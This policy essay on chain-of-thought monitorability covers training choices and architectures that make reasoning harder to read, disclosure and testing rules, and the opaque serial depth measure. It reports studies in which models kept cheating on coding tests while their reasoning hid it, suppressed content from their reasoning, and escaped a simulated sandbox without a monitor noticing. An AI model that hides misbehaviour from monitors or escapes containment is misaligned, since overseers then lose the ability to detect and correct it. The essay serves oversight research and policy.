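METR can't make Anthropic stop a training run or delay a release. When METR found that the February report didn't support its conclusion, it was still up to Anthropic to decide what to do. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an external review of the August report. As thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not done so when the August report came out.

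An auditor without legal powers has to rely on publicity. If METR concluded that a new architecture had made a model dangerously hard to monitor, it could publish the conclusion but perhaps not the evidence, and the company could say it disagreed and release the model anyway. Keeping design details from the public is much easier to justify when the auditor can take the full evidence to a regulator with the power to act on it. The EU's AI Office has such powers and should already receive a general description of the architecture. No American authority has comparable powers over frontier models in general, and the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire will work under a voluntary accord.

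Lehane's proposals would fill only part of this gap. He wants developers to notify victims promptly in writing when a model breaks into another organisation's systems during development, but he does not propose requiring auditors to notify anyone when they find a serious loss of monitorability.

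## Whether developers can know that a training choice reduced legibility

A developer can only disclose what it has found out. OpenAI had run the tests, so it could report that Astra was harder to monitor, but a test score doesn't identify a cause. If nobody can tell which training choices make a model's reasoning harder to read, developers who are required to disclose those choices will either guess or disclose nothing.

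Developers can check legibility fairly easily by reading a few hundred chains of thought to see whether they still make sense. DeepSeek noticed that the reasoning of R1-Zero, an early model it had trained by rewarding results, mixed languages and was hard to follow, so it changed the training for R1. It is much harder to find out whether readable reasoning still gives a monitor the information it needs. Researchers can now predict some losses of that kind before training starts, but they can measure many others only afterwards.

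### Penalising what the model writes

The evidence is clearest for grading the chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes how OpenAI monitored one of its frontier models during training. The model had found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work. A monitor with access to the model's reasoning and actions caught 95% of these cases, while one with access only to its actions caught 60%.

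The researchers then tested whether training with such a monitor could stop the cheating. They gave a less advanced model coding tasks on which it could cheat by editing the tests, and lowered its reward when the monitor flagged its reasoning. With a little of this training, the model became more capable and cheated no more than a model trained without the penalty. With more training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed signs of cheating.

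They could see this only because they could detect cheating without reading the reasoning, by restoring the original tests and checking whether the model's solution still passed. A developer without such a check would see that the monitor flagged cheating less often, but that would also happen if the model had stopped cheating. So a developer that grades the reasoning can know that it risks making the reasoning less legible without knowing whether it has done so.

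When a monitor finds that a model is exploiting a faulty task, the developer normally fixes the task. Baker and colleagues also suggested that after many rounds of this, the only exploits left may be those the monitor can't find, even though nobody ever graded the reasoning. They had found no evidence that this happens, but it would be very hard to detect.

Other researchers have since proposed a way to predict when a reward will damage monitorability. They split the total reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the reasoning text. They expect damage when the two parts conflict, meaning that text which honestly describes the computation needed for a good output cannot score well. A penalty for mentioning cheating creates this conflict on any task where cheating raises the output reward. A reward for reasoning in capital letters doesn't, because a model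 can still describe its cheating in capitals. A reward for logically valid steps may even help, because writing valid steps tends to lead to a correct answer.

The researchers tested the idea by training models with different pairs of rewards on two tasks: inserting a hidden flaw into computer code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. In the coin-flip task, a conflicting length penalty led the model to use abbreviations that readers couldn't interpret with confidence. Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments had found no loss of monitorability.

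A developer can do this analysis before training. However, the prediction depends on facts that the developer may not have. For example, a penalty for mentioning cheating is harmful if cheating is ever rewarded and harmless otherwise, but developers often discover exploitable faults in their tasks only during training. The framework also assumes that the model starts out doing its important reasoning in readable text, an assumption that becomes weaker as models learn to do more without writing.

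DeepSeek's reward for consistent language fits the framework fairly well. A model can describe nearly any calculation in a single language, so the reward shouldn't force it to hide anything. DeepSeek knew that its training had made the reasoning harder to read, and it had measured the small loss of performance that came from using the reward to fix this.

Researchers can also reduce monitorability on purpose. For *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they did this to three kinds of model. They compressed the reasoning of one, trained another against a monitor, and trained the third on documents. Their method then restored much of the lost monitorability in all three. A developer that uses any of these three techniques at full strength can hardly claim that the loss was unforeseeable. If the developer can repair much of the damage, it also has good reason to check for it.

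### What more reinforcement learning does

Ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes is harder to judge, because researchers could plausibly expect it to make reasoning more or less legible. It trains a model to write reasoning that helps it reach the answer, and a monitor can often use that reasoning too. But the training can also let the reasoning get shorter or drift from ordinary language.

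*Monitoring Monitorability*, the December 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues, contains the first systematic measurements of monitorability at frontier scale. OpenAI ran 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, on model versions saved during two frontier training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce it at the scale used at the time. To check that their tests could detect a problem, they also trained some models with direct pressure on the reasoning, and the tests flagged those models.

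OpenAI stressed that this was only two data points and that much larger runs might give different results. Even if one frontier run in three damaged monitorability, two runs chosen at random would still both show no damage 44% of the time.

The same project also examined model size. OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, and gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It used these models to argue that a smaller model that writes more can replace a larger one and be easier to monitor. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, which OpenAI acknowledged might be chance variation between runs. A developer that trained one model with a new architecture and one without it would have the same problem, and would need several of each before it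 could trust a small difference.

Guan and colleagues wrote that the scaling trends they saw "do not seem to give particular reasons for worry", but warned that length penalties and new architectures, among other things, might lower monitorability later. Baker and colleagues had given a similar warning in March 2025, when they hadn't yet found shorter reasoning to be a problem but were tracking it. Eighteen months after that warning, OpenAI found that shorter reasoning accounted for most of Astra's decline.

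The published evidence on controllability would have led developers to a wrong prediction. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models quickly became worse at controlling their reasoning text as developers gave them more post-training and more time to think. In two families of open-weight models, larger models were somewhat better at it, though the effect tapered off. A developer that relied on this research in the spring of 2026 would have expected more reinforcement learning to make its next model less able to disguise its reasoning, but OpenAI then observed the opposite with Astra.

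### OpenAI's November study

The broadest study of these causes so far is OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10, 2026. Wang, Low and colleagues examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models. Pachocki is one of the senior authors.

They studied each factor's effect on monitorability indirectly, using two proxies that OpenAI had also reported for Astra: no-CoT capability and controllability.

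Better pretraining improved no-CoT capability. The researchers measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next token in a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

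Models that are better at predicting text plausibly also do more reasoning without writing it down. When a pretraining text contains "17 × 24 =" followed by the answer, the model has to predict the answer with no room for working. A model that can do the multiplication inside its layers will predict such passages better, so pretraining rewards calculating without writing, even if nobody intended this.

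Some architectural changes also improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could both increase controllability. Developers use model-generated data heavily, for example to train a new model on an earlier model's solutions.

| Factor | What OpenAI found | Proxy affected |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining (lower perplexity) | Increases it | No-CoT capability |
| Architecture | Some changes increase it | No-CoT capability |
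| Reinforcement learning | Can increase it | Controllability |
| Model-generated data | Can increase it | Controllability |

The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. This is much more pessimistic than OpenAI's conclusion eleven months earlier. Both findings can be right, because the older study measured monitorability itself in two runs, while the newer one measured abilities that could undermine monitorability later.

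Developers pretrain models largely to lower their perplexity. If every improvement in pretraining makes reasoning a little less monitorable, a disclosure rule that covers all choices with that effect would require every developer to report routine improvements. These reports would be true but almost useless, because outsiders would learn only that the new model was better than the old one. Outsiders need to know whether a choice reduced monitorability more than they would expect from ordinary progress.

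draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, suggests a practical way to find out. The post, published on December 5, collects evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with no-CoT capability. It calls on all frontier developers to publish the relationship between the two for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Suppose a company's standard models with a certain perplexity could normally solve 10-minute problems without writing anything, and a new model with the same perplexity could solve 25-minute ones. Better pretraining would be an unlikely explanation for the extra 15 minutes, and outsiders could reasonably ask about the architecture.

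Perplexity figures are comparable only if the models predict the same text divided into the same tokens. A new architecture might also itself lower perplexity, and comparing models of equal perplexity would then hide part of the architecture's effect. Even so, a developer could make this comparison with figures it already has.

### How good the proxies are

Neither proxy shows that a monitor will miss anything. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, as models often do. And a model that can leave words out when a tester asks might never do so unprompted.

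The link between controllability and monitorability is especially uncertain. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) mentions research in which more controllable models were more likely to obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring, but it leaves open whether greater control generally means lower monitorability. The paper separates a model's ability to add something to its reasoning, such as a required phrase, from its ability to suppress something. The ability to suppress seems more worrying, since a model mostly has to leave things out to deceive a monitor. A single controllability score that combines both abilities could therefore rise without much new danger.

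The score also depends on how hard the testers try. According to the same paper, stronger prompts, worked examples and small amounts of fine-tuning can raise measured controllability. A company that tests its model with one plain instruction could get a reassuringly low score when a more determined tester would get a higher one.

These doubts should make developers cautious about announcing that a choice "reduced monitorability" when they have measured only a proxy, but they don't justify withholding the measurement. With Astra, both proxies rose and results on the direct monitoring tests got worse, which is at least consistent with the proxies being useful.

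### What happened to OpenAI's confidence about Astra

The November study links controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data. This fits the claim in OpenAI's September system card that architectural changes did not explain Astra's greater controllability.

Pachocki had claimed more broadly that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting worse for reasons other than architecture. By November, he was a senior author of a study that found some architectural changes improve what models can do without a chain of thought.

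Pachocki's claim could still be true, since monitoring could be getting worse for other reasons while architecture adds to the problem. But readers in September could easily have concluded that architecture was irrelevant, which OpenAI's own research doesn't support. That research also doesn't show that recurrent depth explains much of Astra's improvement, because a finding about some architectural changes doesn't establish how much any one change contributed to a particular model. Outside specialists were left discussing "how (or rather, if)" looping relates to hidden reasoning, as Raschka (2026) put it in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

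It also isn't clear when OpenAI knew. Researchers may have a result for months before they publish it, or only a week. If a law had required OpenAI to disclose what it knew about architecture on September 3, an investigator would have had to work out what each team had found by then.

### Trends across companies

UK AISI has tested models from several developers, so it can see whether the decline extends beyond one company. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties the institute tracks are weakening faster than it expected.

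凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. It also reports that no earlier model that UK AISI tested had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. The system card gives lower figures for Astra and its predecessor, but they also show a very large jump.

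UK AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but they still struggled to sustain it when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The institute tested models only under explicit instructions, so the result doesn't establish how often they would leave content out in ordinary use.

In another test, UK AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure was 32% for a newer model, which the institute calls DERWENT without naming its developer.

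The 45% figure excludes the 64% of test runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped undetected in about 16 of every 100 runs. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The test provides no evidence about legibility, because the monitor never saw the model's reasoning. But it undermines the hope that developers can make up for losing the chain of thought by watching actions more closely.

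UK AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Its tests are good evidence of a change across the industry, but they can't show which training choice is responsible because, as Redwood Research points out, released models differ in too many ways at once.

### What a developer could have foreseen

Experts had expected much of this. In May 2026, UK AISI published Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, non-profit groups and universities. It described how the foundations of oversight were likely to weaken if nobody intervened. By December, some of the changes had happened faster than the institute expected, though their direction did not surprise it.

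A developer can often predict whether a training choice will make its own models' reasoning easier or harder to read, but seldom by how much.

| Training choice | What the evidence supports | When a developer could know |
|---|---|---|
| Penalising reasoning that mentions misbehaviour | The model may misbehave without mentioning it | Before training, if misbehaviour can earn a reward |
| Penalising length | Damage if the model has to drop or garble useful steps | Before training in clear cases, otherwise from small trials |
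| Better pretraining | More no-CoT capability | The direction before training, the size afterwards |
| New architecture | Some designs add no-CoT capability | From small comparison models, but the size at full scale only afterwards |
| More reinforcement learning | Little change in monitorability in two 2025 runs, but can raise controllability | By testing during and after training |
| Model-generated data | Can raise controllability | The risk since November 2026 at the latest, the size afterwards |

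Small trials help most with grading, length penalties and architecture, because a developer can cheaply train models that differ only in one of these choices. Google DeepMind used a small run outside production to estimate the effect of training that puts pressure on the reasoning. Such trials may mislead about a frontier model, but they give the developer some evidence of whether a choice makes reasoning easier or harder to read.

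Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell how much each cause contributed to Astra's decline. Shorter reasoning explains most of the drop in the monitoring scores, but it isn't clear why Astra writes less. The cause could be better pretraining, recurrent depth, or some pressure for shorter reasoning that OpenAI has not described. These causes may also interact. A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down will probably respond to a length penalty by dropping steps that a weaker model would have to write out. If so, no single percentage of the decline can be attributed to the penalty, because the same penalty would have had a smaller effect on a weaker model.

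### What "knowingly" could mean

A rule covering training choices that developers know make reasoning harder to read could define "know" in several ways, which would lead to very different disclosures.

A disclosure rule could depend on what the developer knew when it made the choice. This suits people who want to contest an architecture before anyone has trained a large model with it, but at that point the developer has only small trials and general warnings to go on. Korbak and colleagues recommended in July 2025 that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, so no frontier developer can plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk. The rule would cover almost every decision in modern training if that general awareness counted as knowledge, and almost none if the developer had to be sure that the choice would make this particular model less legible.

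A lawmaker could instead base the duty to disclose on what the developer knew at release. The developer should have test results by then, so this standard works well for disclosing scores. It would have covered everything OpenAI published about Astra's monitorability. It works less well for disclosing training choices, because a company can truthfully say that it knows the score fell but not why. It also misses mistakes discovered after release, such as the accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI.

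It is hard to establish what a company knows. An engineer may have noticed in spring that a new length penalty made the model's reasoning terser, while the people who wrote the system card in autumn had never heard of the penalty. A disclosure rule that depends on whether the company knew would lead to long arguments over old messages and give the company a reason to keep its teams from talking to each other.

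The remaining option is to ask whether a competent developer would have run a certain test, and what the test would have shown. This avoids having to establish what anyone at the company believed.

What can reasonably be expected of a developer changes with the state of the science. In early 2025, there was no standard set of tests. Since April 2026, any developer has been able to use most of the datasets and the scoring code that Guan and colleagues released, so a developer would struggle to justify not measuring monitorability at all. Nobody could have expected Google to report Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusual control over its reasoning before the relevant test existed. But when a new test appears, a reasonable developer would run it on the models it still has in use and update what it had published.

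### Why a rule about actual knowledge rewards ignorance

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each give their next model recurrent depth and a stronger length penalty, expecting to save a lot of money.

Alder spends $5 million on small comparison models and finds that its monitor misses 12 of every 100 cases of cheating without the two changes and 20 with them. Birch makes the same changes but trains no comparison models. It would have found the same thing if it had.

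Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose training choices that they know reduced monitorability. Alder has to announce that it made its model harder to oversee. Journalists write about it, and a senator asks for an explanation. Birch truthfully states that it is "not aware of any training choice that reduced monitorability", and a bank chooses it over Alder as a supplier.

Birch didn't have to lie, and perhaps nobody there set out to avoid the truth. The comparison would have taken researchers' time, and other work was always more urgent. But after what happened to Alder, its lawyers and Birch's would have good reason to advise against running the comparison next time.

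The incentive not to test could be strong. If the models needed for testing cost $5 million, and there is an even chance of finding a problem that would cost $40 million in lost business once published, then the expected cost of testing is $25 million. A company would run the tests only if it expected to gain more than that from learning the answer. Some would, since an undetected fault can be very expensive. But a company that planned to keep the cheaper design whatever the tests showed would gain little from running them.

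Courts have a partial remedy, usually called wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. This might apply to Birch if an executive had written, "Don't run the comparison, we won't like the result". It wouldn't apply to a company that had just never made the comparison a priority, though outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two cases apart.

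### A duty to test

Lawmakers could remove most of this incentive by requiring Birch to run the comparison too. Birch would then have to publish the same figures as Alder, so the bank could see that both models had the same problem. Birch could no longer avoid the expected $20 million cost of bad news by staying ignorant, but it could still do so by not making the changes or by repairing the damage.

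A duty to test is also easier to enforce than the rule about actual knowledge, because a regulator would only have to notice a missing report instead of finding out what people at Birch knew. Since a missing report is easy to notice, the fine wouldn't need to be much larger than the $25 million Birch saved by not testing. California's maximum fine would be far too small, but Europe's would be more than enough for a large company.

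OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually become a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but it treats this as a distant goal and is still working on a framework. The November study calls monitorability a core pillar of those safety cases, so tests of monitorability would belong in the documentation. Frontier runs last a long time, so a developer that had to update the documentation at set points would also learn about a decline in monitorability while an earlier saved version of the model was still available.

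The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, which begins after the developer has chosen an architecture and finished pretraining. A duty to test would have to start sooner to be useful for those earlier choices. Before committing to a new architecture, the developer would train several small models with the change and several without, and record the difference in what the models can do without a chain of thought and in what a monitor misses. It could do the same for a length penalty or any reward that depends on the reasoning. Then it would test the finished model at full scale.

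Requiring a full-scale comparison would also be unreasonable. Training a second frontier model without the new architecture could cost as much as training the first, and OpenAI's off-trend medium model suggests that comparing one pair of models might not show whether the architecture reduced legibility. The duty should therefore require a developer to report what it changed, what the small trials showed and how the final model scored, but not how much of the final result each change caused. Alder could write that the monitor missed 8 more cases per 100 in the small trials, that it missed 15 more per 100 with the finished model than with its predecessor, and that Alder did not know what caused the rest of the increase.

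A careless or cynical developer could still satisfy the duty with weak tests. It could measure controllability with a single mild instruction, or choose tasks on which monitors do well. It could also train its small models too briefly, since Baker and colleagues saw an improvement early in training and concealment only later. Someone other than the developer would have to set minimum tests, such as the public evaluations and a required length for the small-model trials. An outside evaluator with access to the company's training records could check that the small models resembled the large one in the ways that mattered.

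Developers may object that they would be publishing noise. If they test enough training choices in enough ways, some comparisons will look bad by chance, and newspapers will report them. Repeating each small run several times and publishing the spread of results would help. It would also help if every developer published, because a reader who saw the same comparison from five companies could tell an unlucky result from a bad design.

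## Whether an architecture can be reported without revealing it

A design's opaque serial depth is the length of its longest computation between readable steps. A developer can calculate it before training, so it doesn't vary by chance from one training run to the next. If a company could publish this number and keep the design secret, people who worry about oversight and people who worry about trade secrets would have much less to disagree about.

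### What the number counts

It would be simpler to count layers, but people disagree about what a layer is, and a new design may have nothing that corresponds to one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a measure from the theory of computation called circuit depth. They treat a model as a circuit of small operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the depth is the longest chain in which each step has to wait for the one before:

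depth(*f*) = the minimum, over all circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path through *C*

Here *f* is the function that turns the model's input into its output. Because the definition takes the minimum, a clumsy implementation doesn't make a model count as deeper. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge lookup table of every input and its output would make any model count as shallow.

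The next step is to mark the points in the circuit that a person could read, normally the tokens. A path ends when it reaches a readable point, and a new one starts there. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest such path.

Finding the smallest possible circuit is usually infeasible, so researchers count the steps in one they know computes the right function, which gives an upper bound on the number needed. Adding numbers in pairs takes only three rounds for eight numbers and ten for a thousand. One toy network in the paper has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Its depth is 9, with two steps in the first hidden layer, four in the second and three at the output.

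Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the same calculation by hand for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each can handle.

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has roughly 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Every model has between 170 and 190 steps per layer, so for ordinary transformers the measure is roughly proportional to the number of layers. It is more useful for designs that differ from the ordinary transformer.

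The researchers also released a program that does the calculation in seconds from a model's code, without a trained model, though its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% too high. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with nearly as many active parameters as Gemma 3 12B, compared with 11,268 for Gemma. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. However, their example had only 28 layers and they measured it on much shorter text, so the experts may not account for much of the difference.

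### Two loops and a thousand hidden steps

Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for a standard transformer under their version of the measure:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers the model keeps for each token as the token passes through the layers, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up.

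A hypothetical model has 100 layers, uses 8,192 numbers per token and processes a text of 131,072 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the last two figures are 13 and 17, which gives 86 steps per layer and 8,600 in total. This simplified count ignores the few steps needed to read in a token and choose the next one. The table compares the model with two variations.

| Invented model | Longest stretch without readable text | Depth | Multiple |
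|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, reasons in text | One pass through the layers | 8,600 | 1 |
| The same layers, looped twice | Two passes | 17,200 | 2 |
| The same layers, passing internal states across 1,000 tokens without writing text | 1,000 passes | 8,600,000 | 1,000 |

The looped model goes through its layers twice and then has to write a token, which ends the path. The last model writes nothing, so each pass continues the path from the one before. If the first model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it would do as many steps in total as the last model, but a reader could check its progress every 8,600 steps.

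According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. The looped model would be about as deep as the deepest of these, while the last model would be about 500 times deeper. Even a crude measure can detect a gap that large.

### What researchers have built

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two layers take in the text, four form a block that the model can repeat, and two produce the next token. When the block runs 32 times, the model has the equivalent of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers.

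The researchers varied the number of loops during training so that the model would work with many different loop counts. Under the stricter scoring method, it solved none of a set of school mathematics problems with one loop and 35% with 32. They also trained a version without loops on the same data. Early in training, when both had seen the same amount of text, the looped version solved 9% and the other 2%. The loops helped, but the looped version also did far more computation per token.

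One set of weights can therefore have many depths. The model can also stop looping early on easy tokens, so its depth varies within a single answer. Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure to track. They would also like to know the usual range of depths and the greatest depth at which the model still performs well. Knowing that last figure would answer Greenblatt's question about whether OpenAI could later increase the number of loops.

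*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each extra loop adds another full pass through the repeated block and increases the memory needed to store internal results for earlier tokens, which the model uses when processing later ones. Geiping and colleagues found a way to save that memory, but it greatly increases opaque depth.

They solve this by reusing the storage. With room for 16 loops, the model overwrites the results of the first loop when it reaches the 17th. When it begins the first loop on the next token, it reads the previous token's results from the 17th loop and builds on them. The hidden computation can therefore get about 16 loops deeper with every token, even if no token gets more than 32 loops. An ordinary looped model also stores hidden results for later tokens, but its early loops can't read the results of its late loops, so its hidden computation doesn't get deeper with every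 token. With shared storage, the model can carry a line of unwritten reasoning through a whole response. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the depth of this reasoning grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

Geiping and colleagues could share storage this way without retraining the model or lowering its score on a test of conversation. They could also start each token from the previous token's final internal state, which saved a loop or two. A company could therefore make a released model thousands of times deeper by changing how it runs the model. A report on depth has to cover the settings in use and measure depth across a whole response. The most natural reading of Pachocki's "within a factor of two" rules out anything like this, but a formal report should do so explicitly.

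The best-known design that reasons without text is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2, a small model, a latent mode in which it writes no words and the numbers from its last layer become its next input. They first trained it on fully written solutions, then replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages.

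Coconut solved 34.1% of the school mathematics problems using six latent steps. The same base model solved 42.9% when trained to write out its reasoning and 16.5% when trained to give only answers. On logic puzzles that require searching through many paths, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues explain that a latent step can keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written step commits the model to a single path.

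The gain on the puzzles probably came mostly from the staged training rather than the latent steps, because a version with the same training but no latent steps scored 95.5%. On the mathematics problems that version scored only 21.6%, so the latent steps did help there. Other researchers have since trained Coconut versions of somewhat larger models, including one with 4 billion parameters in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), but these are still far smaller than frontier models.

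### Text that no longer interrupts the reasoning

A newer design might be easier to sell because the model still writes ordinary text. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) feed the model both the token it has just written and the full internal state that produced it. Their 1-billion-parameter models matched or came close to ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, with negligible extra computation per token.

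Wang and colleagues write that this feedback does not change how the serial depth of writing a response grows. With or without it, producing 1,000 tokens with 100 layers means going through about 100,000 layers in sequence. This is true of total depth, but the feedback also lets the internal state bypass the tokens, which interrupt the path in an ordinary model. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count a whole 1,000-token response as one opaque path, about 1,000 times deeper than a single pass.

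The answer depends on what counts as readable, which researchers don't fully agree on. Some experimental models feed back a blend of several likely next words instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count the blend as readable, since it consists of familiar words and the training hasn't changed. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the human text a model learns from contains no such blends. For a model that reasoned in 1,000 blended steps, the depths calculated under the two rules would differ by a factor of a thousand.

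Sheffield and colleagues set three conditions for calling an output readable. The model must have learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, and its developer must not have added new kinds of output there or changed the model to treat those outputs as some other kind of data. These conditions are stricter than the general advice in the earlier paper and easier to apply, but a company must still use judgement with a new design. It would be better for an outside evaluator to make that decision, or at least to publish the rule the company used.

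### Verifying the figure without seeing the design

Redwood Research suggests that an evaluator could verify a company's depth figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to tell the evaluator if the figures are false. Redwood doesn't describe the procedure in detail, but one is easy to imagine.

The company would run an agreed calculation on its own computers and give the evaluator the result. The evaluator would then interview several engineers separately, asking whether the calculation covered the models that staff use most and whether the company has changed the settings since. The evaluator would also ask whether anything except text passes from one token to the next in a way that lets results from late layers re-enter early ones. The engineers could answer these questions without explaining how the design works.

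Whistleblowing should be quite good at exposing large lies. If a company reported a depth of 2 when the true figure was 1,000, everyone who worked on the software that runs the model would probably know. A report of 1.8 when the true figure was 2.2 could easily escape notice, but it would matter much less. The main weakness is that a company might let only a few people see the full design. If one of them complained, the company could easily work out who it was, so these employees would need protection from retaliation as well as a confidential contact.

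The evaluator also has to check how the company calculated the depth. Every published depth is an upper bound, and a more careful calculation gives a lower one. Three valid calculations for Gemma 3 1B give different figures. Google DeepMind's program gives 5,728, its researchers' hand calculation gives 4,490, and Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 because they allow more work in each step and combine steps where they can.

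For that reason, Redwood Research prefers companies to state depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, using the same method and shortcuts for both. Otherwise, a company whose model was three times as deep as Gemma 3 1B could calculate its own depth the careful way, getting about 5,860, divide by the program's figure of 5,728 for Gemma, and report a multiple of 1.02 instead of 3. Anyone can recalculate the depth of an open-weight model, so outsiders could check that half of the comparison.

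### How much rivals would learn

A multiple reveals less than a design, but rivals can still learn from it. Sheffield and colleagues estimate from trends in open-weight models and computing power that the depth of ordinary transformers would grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. If a company reported that its depth had doubled in six months, rivals would strongly suspect loops. If it reported a multiple of 1,000, they would know that it had found a way to make latent reasoning work at scale, which may be its most valuable secret.

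Reporting the number therefore protects secrecy best for the changes that are least worrying. A company could report a range instead, such as "between 1.5 and 3 times", which would make small changes harder to interpret. But a range wide enough to hide latent reasoning would be useless for oversight. The public can't be told about changes that large without rivals learning of them too.

Reporting a model's depth wouldn't tell rivals how to build it. Geiping and colleagues needed three attempts at the main training run of their looped model. In the first, the model came to represent every token in the same way and stopped improving. In the second, it learned to ignore the loops. They had to change how the model scaled its internal values and lower its learning rate. Disclosing its depth would not have revealed either change.

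### What a low depth can hide

Depth describes what a design permits, so a very deep model might still write out all its important reasoning, and a shallow one might write very little. Hao and colleagues cite an example of the shallow case, an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on written solutions and gradually removed the steps until it gave only answers. The model solved 30.0% of the mathematics problems, nearly twice as many as one trained on answers alone. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that this kind of training does not increase depth.

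Readable text can also fail to explain anything. Experimental models called text diffusion models produce a whole passage at once and revise it repeatedly. If they pass only text between revisions, they count as shallow on both versions of the measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a draft that reads "The answer is 8" followed by one that reads "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the answer changed, but the drafts don't explain why.

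Depth also barely increases when agents share stored internal results instead of written messages, so Redwood Research wants developers to disclose such sharing separately. In an ordinary transformer, those results can feed only into the same or higher layers, so the longest path hardly grows, however much unread work the receiving agent uses.

For large groups of agents, Sheffield and colleagues also propose measuring the total computation in any system whose parts communicate without readable text. If 1,000 agents work side by side and exchange internal states, this total could be 1,000 times that of a single agent, even if the depth is similar. A company that already has deep looped models might find it easy to connect them this way, so it makes sense to report both depth and total computation.

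Depth is least useful when a model becomes harder to monitor because it has become more capable. In the 100-layer example, doubling *d* would add four steps per layer and raise the depth from 8,600 to 9,000, an increase of less than 5%. Better training data would not change the depth. Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth grows roughly as the fourth root of active parameters, so a model with 16 times as many would be only about twice as deep. Yet making a model bigger, like looping, can reduce its need to write out its reasoning, as Raschka pointed out in the dispute over Astra.

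If better pretraining caused most of Astra's decline, an accurate report could have shown almost no change in depth. The report would still have been useful for making architecture a less likely explanation. But a reader who treated it as a measure of monitorability would have been badly misled.

### Comparing growth in capability

Redwood Research's other proxy compares growth in no-CoT capability with growth in overall capability, measured on the same datasets. In symbols:

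excess = *N* − *k* × *C*

*N* is the rise in the no-CoT score, *C* is the rise in the overall score, and *k* is how much the no-CoT score has usually risen for each one-point rise in the overall score. Suppose *k* is 0.8, and a new architecture raises the overall score by 10 points and the no-CoT score by 14. At the usual rate, the no-CoT score would have risen by 8, so the excess is 6.

An evaluator who knows nothing about the design could check that figure by rerunning the tests with reasoning switched off. This is simpler than verifying depth through interviews, although the company would have to provide a version of the model that outsiders don't normally get.

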